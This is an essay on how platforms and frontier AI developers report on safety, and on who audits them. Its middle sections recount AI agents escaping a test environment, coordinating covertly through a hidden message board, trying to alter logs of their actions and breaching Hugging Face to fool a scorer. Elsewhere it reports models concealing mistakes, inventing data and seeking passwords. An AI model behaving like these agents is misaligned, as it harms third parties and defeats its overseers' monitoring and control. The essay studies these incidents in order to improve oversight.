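Nine academics reviewed the first reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published under the stronger code in early 2023. The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds* gives their main result, that 55% of the written answers the code required were missing, or were incomplete because the company's reply was irrelevant or unclear.

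*But did they really?*, a 2024 study of the same reports, also found that data were missing, incomplete or not robust in several cases, and that some of the platforms' claims were doubtful or had already been proven wrong. A voluntary scheme can also lose the company that people most want to read about. Twitter, now X, left the code later in 2023, so readers no longer got its reports.

These problems persisted as companies gained practice. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) scored the completeness of reports by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok for the first half of 2024, then compared the companies' claims with outside sources and a survey of experts. It found a "clear gap" (quoted in Euronews, 2025) between the commitments and verifiable evidence that the companies were carrying them out. The experts surveyed work with EDMO, and many are fact-checkers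 who want more from the platforms, so their opinions deserve less weight than the data missing from the reports.

Country figures matter because a European total can hide a failure in a small country. Estonia has about 0.3% of the EU's population, so if a platform stopped checking posts in Estonian, its European total would hardly move. In *Assessment grid appendix for “Accountability in name only”*, Botan (2026) therefore has assessors answer yes-or-no questions about their own country, such as whether the platform listed its fact-checking partners there. Testing written answers this way takes little effort, because two assessors are unlikely to disagree about whether a list is missing.

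A large figure can also disappear from one report to the next. Google had counted more than 120 million views of fact-checks in the EU every six months from a single feature, which it then removed. EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025), from a network of European fact-checkers, complains that Google apparently didn't tell the task force that oversees the code. The view counts alone never showed that the feature changed anyone's mind. But the earlier reports let the fact-checkers say exactly what Google had withdrawn, which is a good reason to keep a consistent series of figures, even imperfect ones.

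Since 1 July 2025 the code has been part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, a binding law under which large platforms can face fines. The European Commission notes that the signatories asked for this. The first reports after the change cover July to December 2025, according to CADE's *Platforms publish first disinformation reports under DSA-aligned code*. The change gives regulators a reason to read the reports closely, but it doesn't make a table with no denominator easier to interpret.

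### What AI developers report, and to whom

The G7's reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025, consists mainly of written answers to a common questionnaire about how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and so on. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published answers that April. Because the questions are shared, readers can easily find what two companies wrote on the same subject. But a company can answer a question about testing by describing its policy without giving a result, and the framework has no independent check on the answers.

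The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes much further. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under that chapter, developers give their full safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models. In each report, the developer must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification. The public gets much less, because developers publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove sensitive details.

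SB 53, the California law that has required published frameworks since January 2026, also requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model. Some information goes only to the state's emergency office. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar publication duties and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

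| Scheme | What the public can read | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| G7 framework | Answers to a common questionnaire | Nothing further |
| EU code, safety chapter | Summaries, where needed | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |
| SB 53 (California) | The framework, and a report with each new model | Reports of critical incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use |
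| RAISE Act (New York) | The framework | Incident reports |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The company's argument about its overall risk, with redactions | No separate version under the company's policy |

Anthropic writes its Risk Reports under its own policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. It uses them to explain how its models' abilities, the threats it worries about and its safeguards fit together, and what level of risk remains. The advantage over a bare percentage is that outsiders can dispute a particular step, as METR did with the February report's argument about AI speeding up research.

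Companies that report under several of these schemes have begun to combine their reports. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices match both the Californian law and the EU code. The framework covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. This limit matters because OpenAI's most serious known incident mainly involved a model that it never meant to release.

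### What the Hugging Face investigations found

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, its agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI published its account of the causes on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The trouble had begun two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal service that wasn't meant for messages. Agents then used the service as a message board, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the service down, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. But the leaders who handled the incident didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Their repairs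 accidentally wiped it, and on 8 July the agents built another.

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on the 16th. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An alert led OpenAI to its own agents only on 19 July. OpenAI connected them to the break-in on the 20th and said so publicly on the 21st.

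OpenAI wasn't publishing regular figures on all this at the time. But suppose it had been, and had issued a truthful report in mid-July.

| Indicator | What the report could have given | What the investigations found |
|---|---|---|
| Activity monitored | Many of the largest training runs, and most internal use of coding agents | The monitors weren't running on these evaluations |
| Misbehaviour in tests | A rate measured with the safeguards that customers get | Those safeguards can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and they were off |
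| Hacking ability | The share of tasks solved | The scoring didn't check whether an agent had cheated |
| Incidents and time to fix | One service failure, repaired in about three days | The agents had a new message board on the day the repair was done |

All four figures could have been accurate and fairly reassuring. Monitoring coverage is the most troubling, since 90% coverage would have included everything except the place where the break-in started. It might have been better to report coverage separately for training, evaluations and everyday use. But someone would first have had to realise that evaluations were a separate risk, which OpenAI seems to have learned from the incident.

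A written investigation can also produce new numbers. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI concluded that agents with a seemingly impossible task and a very large reasoning budget were the most likely to take increasingly risky steps. Any regulator could now sensibly ask a developer what share of its test tasks might be impossible, a question few people would have thought to ask before July.

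OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the replay tested them on a familiar case. A real escape in September is better evidence because the monitors had not been improved using that case. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. However, this is a single case, and the timings are OpenAI's own.

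### What a second account added

OpenAI also let two outside groups investigate: METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board during the incident and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

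The two accounts put the emphasis in different places. OpenAI called agents looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The distinction matters for prevention. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that already has them and wants to disguise how it got them. (The effort was pointless even on its own terms, because OpenAI's scorer never made the check that the agents feared.)

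The outside report also describes the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which Forlini points out that OpenAI itself left out. Without them, readers might wonder whether careless wording had led to the attack. METR and Redwood Research didn't print the instructions in full either, but they reported that OpenAI clearly told the agents to use only the intended weakness in each target and warned them that other approaches would fail. That makes careless wording a much less likely explanation.

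OpenAI and the three outside investigators agreed to limit the inquiry to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days at the company, but they spent six because it invited them back twice to look at more data. They substantially revised their findings both times. A report written after the second day would have been much less reliable, and readers could not have known that.

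The investigators also had about 1,300 records of agents at work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. That was far too much to read, so they used AI agents to do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. With this warning, which a short table of figures would never have included, readers can discount the report's anecdotes accordingly.

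### Safety cases

Before any damage occurs, a developer can put its reasoning in writing in a document called a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from other dangerous industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use it to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

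A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For a training run, a simple one might look like this:

- **Claim.** Agents in this run won't damage anyone else's computers.
- **First reason.** They can't reach the internet. As evidence, the developer's strongest models spent two weeks trying to get out, under supervision, and failed.
- **Second reason.** If an agent does get out, a monitor will notice and staff will stop the run in time. As evidence, the developer staged 100 escapes, and staff stopped 90 of them before the agent could have done damage.

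Suppose the developer puts the chance of an escape during the run at 1 in 100, and staff fail to stop one escape in ten. The chance of damage is then 1 in 1,000. A reader who saw only that figure could only accept or reject it, but one who also sees the argument can ask whether the monitor is on for every part of the run. If it is off during evaluations, the figure for those is 1 in 100. The reader can also ask whether the two defences are independent, since agents that work together to escape might also work together to evade the monitor. In July, many of OpenAI's agents were trying to alter the records of their own actions.

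On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unplanned behaviour.

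The guidelines cover how developers train models to behave, and how they contain and monitor them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would, among other things, remove faulty tasks from the training data, keep records that agents can't alter, and limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the run has to stop. Several of these measures address specific failures from July, so the written investigation had a practical use.

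Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the proposal by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. This gives them a personal reason to read the safety case. But everyone with a veto works for the company and also has reasons to want the model finished.

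The September guidelines applied only to this kind of training, not to internal or external deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a committee of the board may oversee these decisions. OpenAI says that the new requirements slow its releases, which suggests that they have some practical effect.

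A safety case can still be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the document was full of errors and missed the danger that caused the fire. Almost everyone involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a formality. A company that has already decided to release an AI model may do the same, even though AI developers have no such long record to make them complacent.

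### Where written reports go wrong

Written reports are hard to compare. A customer can see at once that one attack success rate is 2% and another is 8%, but would need days to compare two 80-page arguments and might still not know which company was safer. Companies also choose what to describe in their reports. They can easily copy text from one year to the next, as some did under England's alcohol pledges.

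OpenAI's newer practice of publishing incidents has some of these weaknesses. In September 2026 the company disclosed six incidents it hadn't reported before, in which models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, invented data and looked for passwords they weren't supposed to have. Any employee can now flag a suspected incident. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases, especially those that involve other companies, can take longer. The deadlines are therefore looser for more important incidents like the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI's full report came 36 days after it admitted responsibility.

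Six detailed descriptions are useful, but if staff flagged 200 cases and the company chose which six to describe, readers can't tell whether the other 194 were better or much worse. One remedy is to have someone else, such as a regulator, choose the cases. If a regulator picked 20 of the 200 at random and found nothing serious in any of them, then by the rule of three, serious cases would probably make up less than about 15% of the total. That limit is loose, but it is more than anyone can conclude from examples the company selected.

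Fixed questions, like those in the G7's questionnaire, make reports easier to compare, as long as some of them require a result and not just a policy. Copying is easier to catch if companies have to mark what has changed since the last report. Every incident account could include the same four facts: when the incident began, when the company noticed it, which safeguard failed, and whether anyone had seen a warning earlier. OpenAI's account of July contains all four. The last is probably the most useful, but companies would often prefer to leave it out.

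### Public summaries and confidential reports

Some safety information is dangerous to publish. If a developer reveals which attacks its monitor misses, attackers will use them. Companies also have trade secrets to protect and fear lawsuits, so if every report has to be public, their lawyers will remove anything awkward.

American aviation found a partial solution in the 1970s. Pilots and controllers can send confidential accounts of near misses to NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules. NASA removes the names and publishes the reports others can learn from. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme gets many reports that no one would sign in public, but it can't show how common a problem is because reporting is voluntary.

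California keeps AI incident reports under SB 53 confidential, and from 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may soon work out which companies the summary describes. For example, a reader who learns that one large company's agents broke into another company's servers in July can easily guess whose agents they were.

What officials hear about also depends on how an incident is defined. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue that the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody, met neither condition. An agreement with developers could set a lower threshold for confidential reports than for public ones,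 so that officials hear about escapes that did no harm.

Confidential reporting relies on officials, who can miss things, as the inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did. A public report also reaches people with other knowledge and motives, such as competitors, customers, academics and the victims of an incident. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July probably helped OpenAI work out what its own agents had done, because OpenAI needed to know about the break-in before it could link the agents to it. OpenAI might have taken longer if Hugging Face had told only a government office.

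The two kinds of report can cover the same events in different detail. Officials would receive everything, including weaknesses the company hasn't fixed, the exact tests and the internal argument for going ahead. The public version would contain the figures with their denominators, the timeline of each serious incident and the main steps of the safety case. Many secrets need to be kept only for a while. A developer can withhold the details of a flaw until it has fixed it, then publish them.

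Readers of the public version still need to know what is missing. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report, but the investigators stated at the top that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of the exceptions concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model in the attack, so readers can tell that part of the explanation for the model's behavior is missing.

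Apollo Research has negotiated something similar for an assessment inside OpenAI that began in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article by thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects what readers can judge. It has less freedom to report what employees say. It can't publish information from those conversations unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

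## Who checks the report

A complete and well-written report can still be wrong, so its readers need someone outside the company to check it. Suppose a developer reports that it monitored 90% of its agents' activity last quarter. A checker could try to answer any of three questions about that claim:

- **Is the figure correctly calculated?** The checker takes the records of what the agents did, counts again and sees whether the answer is 90%.
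- **Does the control exist?** The checker finds out whether the monitor is installed and switched on, including in places the report doesn't mention, such as evaluations.
- **Does the control work?** The checker has an agent misbehave and waits to see whether anyone notices.

Checking the 90% figure and testing the monitor are separate tasks, because a company could count correctly while its monitor misses nearly everything, or count badly with an excellent monitor. An accountant with the right records could redo the count fairly quickly, but testing the monitor takes people who know how a model might hide what it is doing. When a company announces an "independent audit" of its monitoring, the term could mean any of these checks, and readers have to find out which.

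### The British data systems

In July 2002 a British MP asked whether the government would have the National Audit Office determine if departments had met their targets. According to Hansard (2002), the parliamentary record, the minister replied that the government had invited the head of the office to validate the systems departments used to report on their Public Service Agreements. This was a narrower task than checking whether departments had met the targets.

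For each indicator, the auditors checked whether the data were relevant, whether the department collected and processed them reliably, and whether it reported the results openly. They did not judge whether the objectives were good. The National Audit Office's *Taking the Measure of Government Performance* (2010) explains that they gave no conclusion on the accuracy of the published figures. A department with a sound system could still publish a wrong number, though this was less likely.

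The office published its ratings for three rounds of agreements. The table combines the 2010 report with the National Audit Office's *Measuring Up* (2009).

| Round | Data systems examined | Fit for purpose | Needed strengthening | Not fit for purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 204 | 30% | 47% | 23% |
| 2004 | 237 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 2007 | 153 | 58% | 33% | 10% |

Some of the faults were basic. The Ministry of Justice's indicator for the efficiency of the criminal justice system used data on budgeted rather than actual spending, and didn't compare costs with the number of offences brought to justice. For 36% of the indicators in the 2007 round, the basis for claiming success was unclear or open to dispute.

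The reviews changed some practices. The Foreign Office used to rely on the opinions of its own staff abroad to measure whether international institutions were getting better at resolving conflicts. After the auditors objected, it put those opinions before panels that included an outside expert and officials from other departments.

It is harder to say how much of the rise from 30% to 58% the auditors caused, because departments replaced many indicators between rounds. Progress was also uneven. An earlier National Audit Office review of 65 systems in six departments found no significant improvement since 2004, and by 2009 the auditors thought improvement had slowed considerably. The Treasury had issued good guidance on designing indicators but didn't make departments follow it.

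Data systems tended to improve when departments kept them from one round to the next, but new systems did not benefit from those improvements. Nearly every indicator in a first agreement with AI developers would be new, so an honest first audit might give results closer to those of 2002 than those of 2007.

### Can auditing become a ritual?

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that much auditing reassures people but tells them little. British governments had been demanding audits of hospitals, universities and many other bodies. Auditors often couldn't judge the work itself, so they examined the organisation's internal controls. Organisations responded by building systems that were easy to audit. Outsiders were reassured, although nobody had established whether the teaching or the surgery was any good. When an audit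 failed to prevent a scandal, people usually asked for more auditing.

The reviews of British data systems partly fit this description, because the auditors examined the systems rather than the figures. But the auditors also rated dozens of systems unfit and published the results by department, which would be very unlikely if the reviews were purely a ritual.

A better reply comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. For one pollutant, these auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, when the true share was 59%, so the audits were much like the empty ritual Power describes.

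The economists then changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the rules changed together, the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Still, it suggests that audits become a ritual because of how people set them up, which people can change.

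### Planting forty violations

An auditor can easily repeat a pollution measurement, and an AI auditor needs a comparable check. One option is to plant violations. Suppose an auditor has agents break the developer's rules 40 times in a month without telling the staff who watch the monitor. If the monitor catches 34 of these violations, its catch rate is 85%.

Forty is a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. A common formula for the range is the Wilson interval:

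(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the share of planted violations that the monitor caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 71% to 93%. If the auditor planted 400 violations and the monitor caught 340, the interval would narrow to about 81% to 88%.

Planting more test violations doesn't show how well a monitor catches kinds of violation that the auditor never planted. Suppose the monitor catches every crude violation, such as an agent copying a password file, but only 40% of subtle ones, such as an agent quietly weakening a security test. An auditor who plants only crude violations will measure a 100% catch rate, however many they plant.

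| What the auditor plants | Crude ones caught | Subtle ones caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 crude, 10 subtle | 30 of 30 | 4 of 10 | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| 10 crude, 30 subtle | 10 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 22 of 40 (55%) |

The monitor is the same in both rows. An auditor who wanted to please the developer could plant mostly crude violations without misreporting anything, so the report should give the results for crude and subtle violations separately. But a result of 4 out of 10 subtle violations has an interval of about 17% to 69%, and the auditor would need to plant many more of them for a precise estimate.

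Compared with this test, a certificate that the developer has a monitoring policy may be weak evidence of good monitoring. Suppose 95% of companies with good monitors have a written policy, and so do 90% of companies with poor ones. A reader who initially put the chance of a good monitor at 50% would raise it only to 51% after seeing the certificate.

The planted test is far more informative. If a good monitor catches 90% of violations like these and a poor one catches 60%, catching 34 out of 40 is about 240 times as likely with the good monitor. That would raise the same reader's estimate that the monitor is good from 50% to over 99%. These numbers are invented, but no plausible numbers would make the certificate better evidence. The conclusion holds only for violations like the planted ones.

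### An auditor whom nobody has defined

Under the Accord, each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the text doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design.

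The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Stricter qualifications would probably bring such firms more business. But anyone can confirm the gap by reading the Accord, and the proposed remedies are common in financial auditing. Auditors would disclose their commercial relationships before starting work, use defined criteria, state what they left out and have someone independent review their work. Desai also concedes that firms like Schellman can't do the whole job, because assessing how a model behaves takes different skills from assessing how a company is run.

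State legislators have addressed parts of the problem. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of large frontier developers. California's AB 1405, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The two ideas work better together, because an audit requirement achieves little if the company can hire a friendly firm, and a register has little effect if nobody has to hire from it.

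The Accord leaves standards to the companies, which have agreed to work on them through the Frontier Model Forum. Some proposals already exist. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing outside evaluations, and the AI Evaluator Forum has a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. According to Desai, the American accountants' institute has joined with the company AIUC to combine a standard review of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

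CNA's report on the 3 December meeting that set the deadline names no auditors. The closest thing to a list of auditors is the four organisations OpenAI announced in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that their work supports its commitments under the Accord.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers host outside evaluators on their premises. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to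 do the same.

A week or so later, the research group GovAI recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such a scheme include continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way for evaluators to escalate concerns. It said evaluators should cover the monitoring of agents inside the company, the permissions those agents have, and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend).

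OpenAI announced its first arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the assessors |
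| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and fix faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with findings also published |

All four could learn things that outsiders normally can't. OpenAI says it gives assessors access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, and lets them talk to engineers, depending on what they need. But it is doubtful that OpenAI has provided the "employee level" access that Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Transluce, an assessor in the pilot, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

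Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, objecting that OpenAI can decide much of what the assessors see and sets different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. thezvi agrees that the arrangement falls short of the September pledge, but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and the investigations valuable. That seems fair. OpenAI's approval of Transluce's staff also seems reasonable, since the agreement describes it as screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which any company would want to do before letting outsiders read its code.

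The limits on publication are a bigger problem. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved a model of this kind. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, the full findings would go to OpenAI's board committee on safety, not to the public.

Transluce can request more access as it works, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This is a useful protection because readers can learn from a refusal. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can explain the effect of redactions and may also explain the other conditions of its work.

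Working inside a company may also make evaluators less willing to criticise it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go for Friday drinks with the staff come to see them as friends. But Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more use to them than none, and it is hard to get that access without making some friends. Nuclear regulators have the same problem with the inspectors they station at plants, and the American regulator moves them to a new site after some years. AI developers could rotate evaluators too, though a six-week pilot is too short for friendship to be its main weakness.

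An evaluator working inside OpenAI might also see somewhat better behaviour than customers do. In August Transluce found that models gave slightly more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee.

### What government testers can see

Government institutes don't rely on fees from developers, but they still need a developer's permission to test its models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) describes how unevenly companies had kept a 2023 promise to give the British institute that access. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had also shared any before. The full American agreements of August 2024 were not public, and the announcement didn't cover what would happen if a company ignored a bad result.

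The American executive order of June 2026 gave the government 30 days to review a model in its voluntary tests, down from 90 in a draft, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Thirty days is much longer than the three days Apollo had for GPT-6 Astra. It is enough time to run existing tests but not to build difficult new ones, since the British institute spent five months building its hardest simulated network. A government that wants to use its 30 days well therefore has to build its difficult tests before it sees the model.

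Access also limits what reviewers can check. They can test a model's safeguards with just a copy of the model, but to check a company's figures on monitoring, they need access to its records and training runs. Officials need the same access to get the facts before bargaining.

### Cost, secrecy and who pays

Outside checking would cost little by these companies' standards. If each of the Accord's six signatories hosted a team of six all year, the same size as Apollo's, that would take 36 people. Even at $1 million each, close to what Haven reports for some leading private-sector researchers in 2024, they would cost $36 million a year. Computing and support staff would add to that, but the companies could still afford it.

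Finding enough qualified people is harder. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which would take far more than six people per company, and companies can outbid nonprofits and governments for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessor could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. A single assessor would also keep scarce experts in one place. But the government would have to pay enough to retain them, and the assessor's blind spots would affect every company's assessment.

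Adding evaluators also adds places where dangerous models run with their safeguards off, so evaluators need checking too. OpenAI has disclosed that Irregular, one of its outside testers, misconfigured an environment that was supposed to be isolated, which let models reach the public internet. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators with the developer allows deeper access under stronger security, since sensitive material can stay on the developer's premises. GovAI is probably right about leaks, but models can also escape from a developer's own environment, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did at OpenAI.

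A developer may keep information secret to protect the public or only to protect itself, and outsiders can't easily tell which. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published results. METR disclosed this at the top of the published results, so readers could at least take it into account. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, not technical. Letting a government institute read the full report and say publicly whether the redactions changed its meaning could limit this.

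The Accord's companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, and OpenAI could decline to invite it back. Access may matter to a nonprofit as much as a fee does to an accounting firm, so refusing payment removes only part of the conflict.

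Gujarat's rules could work for AI as well. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign each an auditor for a fixed term that the company couldn't end early. A second team would then repeat some of the first team's tests, perhaps planting ten more violations of a kind the first team hadn't tried.

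## What follows when a commitment is missed

An auditor can report that a company has broken a promise, but can't make the company do anything about it. In many negotiated agreements, the main penalty for failure is that the government then passes the law it would have passed without the agreement. Governments have also paid organisations for success and sacked managers for failure, and there is fairly good evidence on how well that worked.

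### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements that polluters join because they expect legislation if they refuse. In a simplified version, the law would cost a company C, and the government would pass it with probability p if the company didn't sign. Refusing therefore costs p × C on average, so the company gains by accepting any voluntary measures that cost less.

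Suppose the law would cost a company $50 million. If the chance of legislation is 20%, the company will accept up to $10 million of voluntary effort. If the chance is 60%, it will accept up to $30 million, even though the law is no stricter. A company that bargains well may commit to only $5 million, because officials don't know what the law would cost it. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) concludes that the environment could end up better or worse protected, depending partly on who has the bargaining power and how strong the threat of legislation is.

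The p × C rule assumes that signing removes the threat of a law completely. In the United States it may not, because a company that signs an agreement with the White House can still face new laws in California or New York. If signing only cuts the chance of a law from 60% to 20%, that 40-point reduction is worth $20 million to the company, so it won't spend $30 million.

The rule also leaves out competitors. A law would bind the whole industry, so each company might hope that the others will do enough to prevent one. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry with a shared target and the threat of a tax, and finds that some firms have a reason to join despite the temptation to free-ride. The Accord looks a little like this, since Amazon and Microsoft stayed out but would benefit if it delayed a law.

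The rule also does not distinguish between spending money and reducing risk, and a company can easily spend $30 million on visible measures that achieve little.

C could even be negative for some careful companies, because a law that forces careless rivals to spend more may help them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter guardrails on 30 November. If these companies would welcome a law, the threat of one gives them little reason to make concessions, though they may still fear a law that someone else writes.

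The chance of a federal law also looks low. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, President Trump posted that he would "only encourage AI" and leave it to law enforcement to step in if necessary. If companies put the chance at 5%, they would have reason to spend only $2.5 million to avoid a law that would cost them $50 million. An agreement can make a law even less likely. Böhringer and Rutherford note that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several rich countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes.

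### The carmakers' 140 grams

In 1998 the European carmakers' association agreed with the European Commission to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, a quarter below the 1995 average of about 186 grams. The agreement set no fines, but the Commission said it would propose a law if the industry missed the target.

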